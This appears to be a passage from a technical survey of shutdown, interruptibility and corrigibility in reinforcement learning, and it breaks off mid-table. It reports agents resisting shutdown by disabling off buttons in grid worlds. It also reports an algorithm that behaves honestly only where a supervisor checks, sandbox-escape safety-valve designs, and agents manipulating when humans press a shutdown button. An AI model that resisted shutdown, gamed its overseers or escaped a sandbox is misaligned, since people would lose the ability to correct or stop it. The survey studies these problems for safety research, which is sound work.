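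They also identify a problem with combining subtraction and multiplication. If the reward includes an energy penalty, multiplying by 1 − δ shrinks the penalty too. Suppose the robot earns 1 for its task and loses 0.4 for the energy it uses. At δ = 0.25, it earns 0.75 and loses 0.3. A robot that strains its motors tends to use more energy and exceed its limits at the same time, so the multiplication shrinks the penalty just when the robot uses the most energy. The team replaced the penalty with a bonus for using little energy, which a violation can only reduce.

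Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a different weakness while training a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. Because the formula divides by the largest recent violation, large violations in one phase of the mission make δ almost zero for small ones in another, even where precision matters most. The researchers split each affected constraint into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies on contact with the debris. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials.

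Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) develop the theory behind such methods in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They replace r with αr and γ with αγ, where α = 1 − δ is the probability of continuing, and show that this amounts to maximising reward while keeping the probability of survival above some level. To demand more survival, a designer can add a constant bonus to every reward, since a plan that survives longer collects more of it. The bonus would change nothing in an ordinary decision process that runs forever, because every plan would collect the same amount. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, the method produced its most realistic walk after 21 million training steps, while an established method needed 90 million for a similar result.

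### Losses that stop at zero

A shutdown can take away at most the whole future, whereas costs can add up without limit. Milosevic and colleagues set α, the chance of survival, to e<sup>−bc</sup> for a violation of size c, where b controls how strict the method is. With b = 0.2, a violation of 50 leaves almost no chance of survival, so a violation of 1,000 can hardly lower it further. If one run in ten contains a violation and the others contain none, the average chance of survival is about 0.9 whether the violation is 50 or 1,000, but the average violation rises from 5 to 100. They consider a cumulative cost budget more natural for something like fuel, where the total matters.

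The same limit on losses applies when an agent shuts down because it runs out of a resource. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose rewards and losses change a budget, and that must stop when the budget reaches zero. An agent like this can't lose more than its remaining budget, which encourages it to take risks. But it also gets no more rewards once it stops, which encourages caution.

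Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If satisfaction is at 10 and one answer remains, the assistant can lose only 10 with either answer. The moderate answer then averages 8 for the assistant and the detailed one 9, so it gives the detailed answer, although the moderate one would be better for the user on average.

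If satisfaction is at 30, a bad moderate answer no longer ends the conversation, but a bad detailed one still does. The detailed answer is still worth more to the assistant when one or two answers are left, but with four left the moderate answer is worth more, because the assistant would lose more if the conversation ended.

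## When does shutdown cost an agent nothing?

An agent gains from resisting shutdown only if running is worth more to it than being off, and resource costs can make running worth less. Suppose the agent with 100 units of energy also loses 60 units of utility just by running. Its best plan nets 50 before that loss, so running is worth −10. Shutting down before it starts gives it 0, so it prefers to be off and would give up as much as 10 to be shut down.

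Whether the agent prefers to run also depends on the price of energy. If energy costs 1 per unit instead of 2, the agent's best plan nets 100 before the running cost of 60, and 40 after it. At that running cost, the agent prefers to run as long as energy costs less than about 1.67 per unit.

A charge per unit of energy, however high, can't make shutdown attractive on its own, because the agent can stay on, use no energy and get 0, which is no worse than being off. The value of running can fall below zero only if there is a cost that lasts exactly as long as the agent runs. If the agent has to pay the 60 in advance, shutting down doesn't refund it, so the agent gains 50 by continuing to run and has its usual reason to resist shutdown.

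### Exits in a grid world

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) works through a standard textbook example with a cost of this kind. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, starting in the top left corner. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. The bottom right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly above it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot hits a wall, it stays where it is.

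The robot also receives a fixed reward at every step that doesn't end at an exit. This reward is usually negative, to represent time and energy, and the robot can stop receiving it only by leaving the grid. The best plan depends on the size of this reward. The last column of the table shows the best move from the third square of the top row, which is two moves from the −1 exit and three from the +1 exit.

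| Reward per step | Best plan | Move from the third square |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever | Any direction |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for +1 without any risk of −1 | Left |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to +1, with a small risk of −1 | Left |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, despite the risk of −1 | Down |
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is −1 | Right |

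These cases leave gaps, where the best plan may differ again.

When the penalty per step is very small, the robot is extremely cautious. If it lands beside the −1 exit, it pushes against the wall on the other side until it slips up or down, which takes five tries on average. At a penalty of 0.02 per step, those tries reduce its total reward by 0.1. Moving straight down towards the +1 exit would usually be quicker, but the robot would have a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit on each attempt.

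At a step cost of 0.04, moving left from the third square of the top row is worth 0.651 and moving down, past the −1 exit, is worth 0.632. A somewhat higher step cost makes moving down the better choice. *Making Complex Decisions*, a textbook chapter, sets the task of finding every such threshold, with the hint that the value of any fixed plan varies linearly with the reward per step. A plan's value is the average reward at its exit, minus the step cost times the average number of steps. The robot switches plans at the step cost where the two have equal value.

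For example, if moves never slipped, the robot in the third square could reach −1 one step sooner than +1. Choosing −1 would lower its exit reward by 2, so it would do this only if the penalty per step were more than 2. Slips lower the threshold, partly because a robot heading for +1 may end up in −1 anyway.

A shutdown usually brings no reward or penalty of its own, so neither exit is quite like one. Suppose the starting square also had an off switch worth 0. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the robot would ignore the switch, because setting out is worth about 0.75. If the penalty were more than about 0.18 per step, setting out would be worth less than 0, and the robot would switch itself off.

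### Why the zero point matters

Martin and colleagues prove two results about an ideal agent that knows the true probabilities in its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Immediate death has a value of exactly 0 because no rewards follow it, so it is worse than any action with a positive value and better than any with a negative one.

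The result is surprising because adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change how plans rank. If every plan runs forever, adding b to each reward raises the value of every plan by b/(1 − γ). If a plan ends in the agent's death, the extra b is added only until then, so the ranking can change.

If an agent can earn 0.6 at every step forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. The designer can prevent this by treating death as a state with its own reward at every step and subtracting 1 there too. Dying is then worth −10, and the agent prefers to live. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the agent's preference, because the value of dying stays at 0.

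A running cost subtracts a constant from every reward for as long as the agent runs. Milosevic and colleagues make the opposite change, adding a constant bonus to every reward so that their agents value survival.

Martin and colleagues also consider AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn how its environment works. AIXI can never observe its own death, so everything it observes is consistent with being safe. Suppose such an agent starts by giving equal probability to a safe environment and to one with a 10% risk of death at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it gives the risky environment has fallen to 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate approaches zero, whatever the true risk. Such an agent has less and less to gain from reducing the risk of shutdown, even if its rewards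 are positive. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

### Penalties that termination cancels

Negative rewards can also make the training method fail when it multiplies a robot's present and future reward by 1 − δ for violating a limit. If the total reward is negative, a larger δ brings it closer to zero. For example, a robot that receives 1 for its task and −1.5 for energy use has a total of −0.5 for that step. A violation with δ = 0.25 raises this to −0.375, and one with δ = 1 raises it to 0.

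Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that even when the total is positive, a robot that breaks a limit to do its task better gains twice, because the violation also shrinks its energy penalty. When the robot violates a hard constraint, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears, so it loses no more by using far too much power than by using slightly too much.

For their lunar robot, they replaced this penalty with a bonus proportional to e<sup>−P/μ</sup>, where P is the power the robot uses and μ is half the motors' normal peak power. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power and falls to about 14% of that maximum at the motors' normal peak. They also made every other part of the reward non-negative.

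Non-negative rewards also give an ideal agent a reason to stay alive, according to the first result of Martin and colleagues. This is useful in a walking robot, which should avoid falls, but if people may need to switch an agent off, such rewards give it a reason to prevent shutdown.

### Making shutdown the goal

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that gains by dying would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

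Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar idea in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work only if it can't achieve that. Designers place the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate it. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that any dangerous capability would let the AI out. They put an off button just outside the inner sandbox.

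For example, designers may worry that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web. They could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down after a single visit, and tell the AI about it. An AI without web access would carry on with its work, while one that gained access would visit the page and shut down.

Conitzer doesn't claim this would necessarily work. The AI might shut itself down in a way that destroys much else, or first build other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might also delay shutting itself down while it made major changes to the world so that its plan couldn't fail. People might also restart it with a stronger inner sandbox each time it escaped, until it was capable of serious harm. A preference for being off therefore doesn't make an agent passive, as Thornley's first theorem implies.

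### When more computation no longer pays

An agent can also reach a point where it has nothing left to gain by running. Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes an agent that loses utility for the computation it uses while solving a series of increasingly difficult puzzles. It can go back and check its answers, but eventually the computation needed for further work would reduce its utility more than the work would add. The agent then does best by cutting its computation as far as it can, which might include switching itself off.

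Suppose each correct answer is worth 1 and each attempt costs 0.35. The agent has a 90% chance of solving the first puzzle, 80% for the second, 70% for the third and so on. It attempts six puzzles and then stops, because attempting the seventh has an expected value of only 0.3, which is less than the cost. If each attempt cost 0.95, it would attempt none.

When an agent expects no more worthwhile work and idling uses no computation, running and being off have the same utility, so it has no reason to resist or seek shutdown. If idling uses any computation, which lowers its utility, it prefers to be off. The chance of more work can change this preference. If the agent has a 10% chance of receiving another puzzle that would add a net 0.5 to its utility, staying on adds 0.05 in expectation, before subtracting the effect of idling. The agent then stays on if waiting lowers its utility by less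 than 0.05.

### The off-switch game

So far, the agent has known how much running is worth to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that doesn't. Its objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it is unsure what the human values. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
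- It can propose the action and wait. The human either lets it proceed, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The human knows U, so if she is rational, she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as the assistant knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

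If a power cut stopped the assistant from booking, it would lose 10 in expected utility. But if Alice refuses, the booking must be worth between −40 and 0 to her, or −20 on average. The assistant can infer from her refusal that going ahead would be bad by its own objective, so it loses nothing by stopping.

This works only if the human's decision is a good guide to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't. A robot that is certain of U waits only if it expects the human to make no mistakes.

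They also model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot proceed with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

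σ²S − |m|C

Here S is the average rate at which her probability of letting the robot proceed rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her decision had nothing to do with U. Waiting is better for the robot when it is uncertain enough, and her decision informative enough, for the first term to exceed the second.

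Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less useful work. The human is also the robot's only source of information in this model. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and decide for itself.

Even when the human is rational, an agent may do better by acting without asking if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. On version 1.0, old code is worth 3, but modern code crashes the computer, for −5. If the assistant asks, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The assistant does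 best to ask if the code is modern but to run it without asking if it is old, because asking about old code makes no difference on version 2.0 and would lose 3 on version 1.0.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that an uncertain agent might still not defer, partly because it might not value learning. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly when it receives new evidence. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. An agent that doubts its own ability to revise its probabilities may also turn down free information. Neth expects advanced agents to have such doubts, since exact revision is often too hard to compute.

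Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that does value learning. Suppose the assistant is more confident about the hotel, and puts its value to Alice between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose there is a probability ε that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

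0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, so the assistant books without asking. At ε = 2%, the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after a refusal, so stopping is a loss again. The assistant would be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then ignore it. But deferring also means obeying her, and Neth points out that the argument for the value of information supports only learning from her.

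How much error the assistant tolerates depends on how harmful it thinks the action could be. In Russell's original version, where the booking could be worth as little as −40, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until ε reaches about 31%. This fits Thorstad's objection to using Thornley's first theorem to predict catastrophe. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences may prefer to be off. Anyone who still expects resistance would have to assume that the agent is badly confused about those preferences or largely indifferent to them.

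Neth's argument shows how such confusion could arise. If the human has any chance of erring, an agent confident enough in its plan will treat a refusal as a mistake. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but people need the off switch most when it isn't. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly. But if humans can send misleading signals, designers must instead give the agent suitable initial beliefs about those preferences, which Neth expects to be just as hard.

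## In what sense does shutdown come from outside the objective?

The objective of the agent with 100 units of energy counts the results of its work and the energy it uses. It doesn't mention an off switch, and an operator decides whether to press one. Shutdown therefore seems to come from outside the objective, but that impression runs together three separate claims:

1. Shutdown has no term of its own in the objective.
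2. Someone other than the agent decides whether shutdown happens.
3. The objective still ranks the outcomes that shutdown leads to.

All three are true of this agent. A shutdown before it starts would forfeit the 50 it could gain by working, and it can work this out without a term for shutdown in its objective. So it has a reason to interfere whenever its actions can change what the operator does. Similarly, a farmer who wants a good hay crop covers his hay against rain, even though he doesn't care about rain as such and can't control the weather.

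The second claim may be only partly true. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat a person's request for shutdown and the shutdown itself as separate events. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The person decides whether to end the conversation, but the chatbot can influence that decision by what it writes, and it might open a new chat window after being told to stop.

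To remove the reason to interfere, designers have to change the third claim. One way is to train the agent so that what it learns doesn't reflect the loss from being stopped. Another is to compensate the agent for the loss.

### Termination and truncation

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to estimate the value of its future from experience. After each step, the algorithm computes a target for the state the agent has just left, which is the reward received plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. It then moves the old estimate for the state just left part of the way towards that target.

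Researchers usually train agents in episodes. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* depends on the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure at the task. No rewards can follow, so the value of the future is zero. *Truncation* means that time ran out although the agent could have continued, so the algorithm uses its estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

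Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, with γ = 0.95, and correctly values its current state at 20. It takes one more step, and the episode ends.

- If the algorithm treats the end as termination, the target is 1 + 0 = 1.
- If it treats the end as truncation, the target is 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20.

An algorithm that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the target would lower it to 18.1 in the first case and leave it at 20 in the second, even though the agent had the same experience both times. After many terminations, the agent's estimates would favour actions that put off the end, but truncations would not have this effect.

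Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, a driver can take the last bend so fast that the car would crash just after the line. If it is a truncation, the driver learns to finish as if the race would continue, which is slower but safer.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn under each treatment. One test used a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and the episode ended after three steps.

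| Treatment of the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Termination, without showing the agent how much time was left | Always head for the nearest goal, even if there isn't enough time to reach it |
| Termination, showing the agent how much time was left | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stay put |
| Truncation | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot. When it knew the time left and the limit counted as termination, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, even though it would have fallen if the run had continued. When the limit counted as truncation, the robot could train on episodes of 200 steps and then hop for at least a million. In another task, agents controlled a ball that had to push a cube to a series of targets. After training on episodes of 50 steps,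 an agent that treated the limit as truncation reached far more targets in runs of 1,000 steps than one that treated it as termination.

In a simpler problem, an agent can exploit the end of an episode. It can wait, for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 immediately but −1 at every later step. An agent that knows when the episode will end waits until the last step and then jumps, because the episode ends before the negative rewards begin.

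The researchers set the time limit in all these tasks, and the reward had no term for it. Only the third claim changed, because termination made the agent's estimates reflect the loss of later rewards and truncation didn't. But none of the agents could affect the time limit, so the experiments show how an ending changes an agent's plans, not whether the agent would try to prevent it.

### Interrupting a learning agent

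*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) extends the idea to a button that people press while the agent is learning. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) states the requirement that interrupting an agent must not teach it to avoid later interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong argue that interruptions should count as external to an agent's task. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, a trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers still consider the outdoor work more important.

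"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes overriding the robot's actions, for example by making it stand still, instead of changing what it observes. The learning algorithm then treats the interruption as if the robot had chosen to stand still. The paper calls an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during learning, it still tends towards the behaviour that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again.

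Not every algorithm has this property. Suppose an agent can stay in one room, where no one interrupts it, and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to a second room. It can earn 1 there too, but an operator interrupts it on at least half its visits, and each interruption reduces its reward for that step to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them, while staying is worth 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first room.

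Whether an agent learns this depends on a detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the value of each action in each state. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state where working is worth 20 and standing still is worth 0. An operator then makes it stand still.

- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action, so with γ = 0.95 its target is 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20.
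- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent *actually* takes next, so its target is 1 + 0 = 1.

These are the same targets as for truncation and termination. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the one the operator forced on it.

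The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the operator can't interrupt it every time from the start. The probability of interruption has to rise gradually towards 1. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent shutdown. The result therefore covers pauses and overrides after which the agent carries on. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist interruption.

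An agent that acts as if no one will interrupt it again also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at 2 a.m. every night, which the agent should prepare for by putting its work in order.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) shows that Q-learning alone isn't enough. A simulated robot earned 10 points for each step in one square of a grid and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that moved the robot away from its square. The robot could go to the button and disable it.

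| When the interruptions happened | Did the robot disable the button? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 9,967 |
| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training | Yes | 9,945 |

A robot that had never lost reward to the button during training accepted the loss afterwards, while one that had lost reward this way learned that a detour to disable the button was worthwhile. Here the robot was in a different place after an interruption, and it probably learned from this as it would from any other event in its environment.

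To remedy this, Riedl and Harrison switched the robot's sensors and controls to a simulation during an interruption, so that its sensors showed it still working. The robot then left the button alone and recorded the full 9,967, although it spent 263 steps away from its square or returning to it. The remedy depended on bringing the robot back carefully. When they returned control immediately, moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from its square, the robot disabled the button every time.

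### Algorithms that ignore interference and algorithms that avoid it

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test in which an agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50, losing 1 with each step. In the corridor, there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, while it keeps losing 1 per step. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route to press a button.

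An algorithm called A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, a more elaborate form of Q-learning, avoided pressing it only after the researchers changed its code. When an interruption replaced the action the agent proposed, Rainbow had to learn from the action that was carried out. Otherwise, the interruption would have looked like a property of the corridor, as if moving forward there often failed.

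Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy selects. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function that gives the probability that each action is carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. The function can represent a supervisor who overrides the agent, or a damaged motor.

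They compare four algorithms. Q-learning and "Virtual Sarsa", which works like Orseau and Armstrong's corrected Sarsa, learn the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the actions that actually happen, so it anticipates later modifications but ignores any modification of the current action. The fourth, an evolution strategy, varies whole policies and moves towards those that earn the most total reward, so it takes every modification into account.

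In one of their environments, an agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and one time in ten it gets the other. It receives a reward of 2 in reality or 0 in the simulation for completing the task honestly, and 3 or 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which gives it a reward of −3.

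| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that always chose reality and was always honest would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because those algorithms reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

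They also ran the four algorithms on versions of two tests from Leike and colleagues. One was the corridor with the off switch. In the other, an agent on its way to some gold can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

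An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions also ignores harmful interference. To get good behaviour in both tests, a designer has to specify which interference the algorithm treats as part of the world. Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it learned from the actions the agent selected rather than the actions carried out after the whisky changed them.

The agents that ignore the switch aren't maximising expected utility in the world they are in. Q-learning earned −2.6 where 2.7 was possible. These results show that some methods train agents that depart from the ideal in a useful way, so they don't contradict the argument that an ideal agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

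### Paying for the loss

*Utility indifference* aims to remove the reason an agent that maximises expected utility has to interfere with its shutdown button. It adds utility after a button press to make up for what the press takes away. Soares and colleagues examine it using two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down and applies only if someone presses the button.

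The simplest version is a fixed payment. Suppose an operator may press the button before our energy-using agent starts work worth 50. If the agent gets 30 for shutting down, running is still worth 20 more, so cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to it. If it gets 70, it would instead give up as much as 8 to raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.5. Soares and colleagues prove that a payment that is too low encourages an agent to prevent a press and one that is too high encourages it to cause one. They warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people press it. (Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem doesn't forbid agents to encourage their own shutdown, since this may be desirable when carrying on would lead to catastrophe.)

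A payment of 50 balances the two outcomes, but only while the work is worth 50. If the price of energy falls from 2 to 1, the work is worth 100 and the agent has a reason to resist again. Riedl and Harrison mention the difficulty of finding the right payment as a drawback of this approach. Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed, adjusts the payment to each action the agent could take before a press:

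payment = (expected utility of normal work if no one presses) − (expected utility of shutdown if someone does)

Adding a compensating term to the shutdown utility makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button. The term doesn't depend on what the agent does after a press, so the agent can't increase it by refusing to stop, and shutting down is still its best response. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't sacrifice any value from its normal work just to change the chance of a press.

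But they also find that the agent won't sacrifice anything to make sure a shutdown works. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would reduce the value of its work by 0.1. The agent won't give up that 0.1, even though the shutdown utility is −1,000 instead of 0 if the machines don't obey.

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
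|---|---|---|
| Normal work, if no one presses | 49.9 | 50 |
| Shutdown utility, if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Payment after a press | 49.9 | 1,050 |
| Total, pressed or not | 49.9 | 50 |

The payment cancels the whole penalty, so the agent leaves the machines running to save the 0.1. The same reasoning applies to any new agents it builds.

Another failure arises because the agent judges its actions by what it expects *if the button is not pressed*. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and 0 on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button will stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. By the same logic, the agent would remove a device that presses the button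 on heads, and might try to stop people from shutting it down after good news.

A later proposal, *causal indifference*, has the agent consider what would happen if something set the button from outside, without treating the button's state as evidence about anything else. The coin is then worth 5 with or without the arm. Carey and Everitt report that this also encourages the agent to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that can't be shut down. But it doesn't encourage the agent to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

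How designers define the compensating reward also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version equal to the reward the agent would expect once it reaches a state where the button matters. The agent may still gain by avoiding that state, for example by taking the button apart and using the parts for something else.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method, applicable to any goal, that meets four of the five requirements Soares and colleagues set, with an extension for the remaining one, which concerns new agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adds a term to the objective that is 1 if the shutdown button works and 0 if it doesn't. This term ranks above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a broken button. Because shutdown access then has its own term, the first claim no longer holds.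 The paper also proves that an agent can satisfy its definition of corrigibility without benefiting people overall.

### Can any event be rewritten as a cost?

The subtitle of *The Veto Variable* calls human override a "goal-independent cost term". This suggests an objection to the distinction between inside and outside the objective: every event that matters to an agent changes its expected utility, and one can always write that change as a cost.

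The arithmetic supports this objection for an ideal agent. A 20% risk of shutdown before our agent starts lowers its expected utility from 50 to 40, and so does a fixed deduction of 10. If the agent could remove either one by giving up 4, it would gain a net 6 either way. Shutdown is therefore not special just because the objective has no term for it.

However, rewriting can make a difference to an agent that learns. A Q-learning agent ignores an interruption that replaces its action but responds to one that appears as a change in the world. Some interventions can't be rewritten this way. Langlois and Everitt's supervisor reacts to what the agent *would* do in a simulation, so its decision depends on the agent's whole policy, not only its action in the current state.

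Two differences remain even for the ideal agent: who controls the event, and whether the agent's own ranking endorses it.

| Event | Who controls it | Change in utility, by the agent's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after 25 units, because the next isn't worth its cost | The agent | None |
| An operator shuts it down after 16 units | The operator | Loses 2 |
| An operator shuts it down before it starts | The operator | Loses 50 |
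| An operator shuts it down before it starts, when running would cost it a further 60 | The operator | Gains 10 |
| Someone imposes a flat charge of 10 | Someone else | Loses 10 |

When the agent stops after 25 units, the decision is its own and there is nothing it would rather do. It has a reason to interfere only when someone else's decision leads to an outcome it ranks lower and it can affect that decision. If it can't affect the decision, as with the hopping robot's clock, it can only adapt its plans.

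An operator may also have less control than it seems. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do great harm, so a sensible operator would leave it on. They set three conditions: the agent shuts down when asked, it makes sure that people ask whenever carrying on would be worse for them than stopping, and shutting it down never leaves them worse off on average than a neutral baseline. They prove that an agent meeting all three does no harm on average. The conditions cover only the agent's behaviour and its consequences, so they apply whether or not the agent maximises a utility function.

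By these two tests, some costs resemble shutdown more than others. Like an early shutdown, the flat charge in the table comes from someone else and leaves the agent worse off by its own ranking. By contrast, the agent decides whether to incur the cost of the 26th unit of energy, and its own objective gives it a reason not to.

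## Would an agent try to escape its own resource costs?

An agent that declines a 26th unit of energy because of the cost term in its objective would not delete that term, even if it could. After the deletion, the agent with 100 units would use them all and score 200 by its new objective. But it has to decide before the deletion, using its current objective, which subtracts 2 for every unit. By that objective, the deletion would lower its net utility from 50 to 0.

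The agent would even give something up to protect the term. If a software fault had a 20% chance of erasing it, preventing the fault would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 units of expected utility.

### How an agent judges changes to itself

This reasoning assumes that the agent evaluates the future in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate the alternatives with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that gives every outcome the highest possible utility. Whether it uses the bug depends on its design:

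- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the objective it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present objective, but assumes it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present objective and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its chess objective alone, because a player that is satisfied with every outcome will win fewer games. The same three designs would treat the energy charge as follows:

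| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps the cost term | Value it expects if it deletes the term | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
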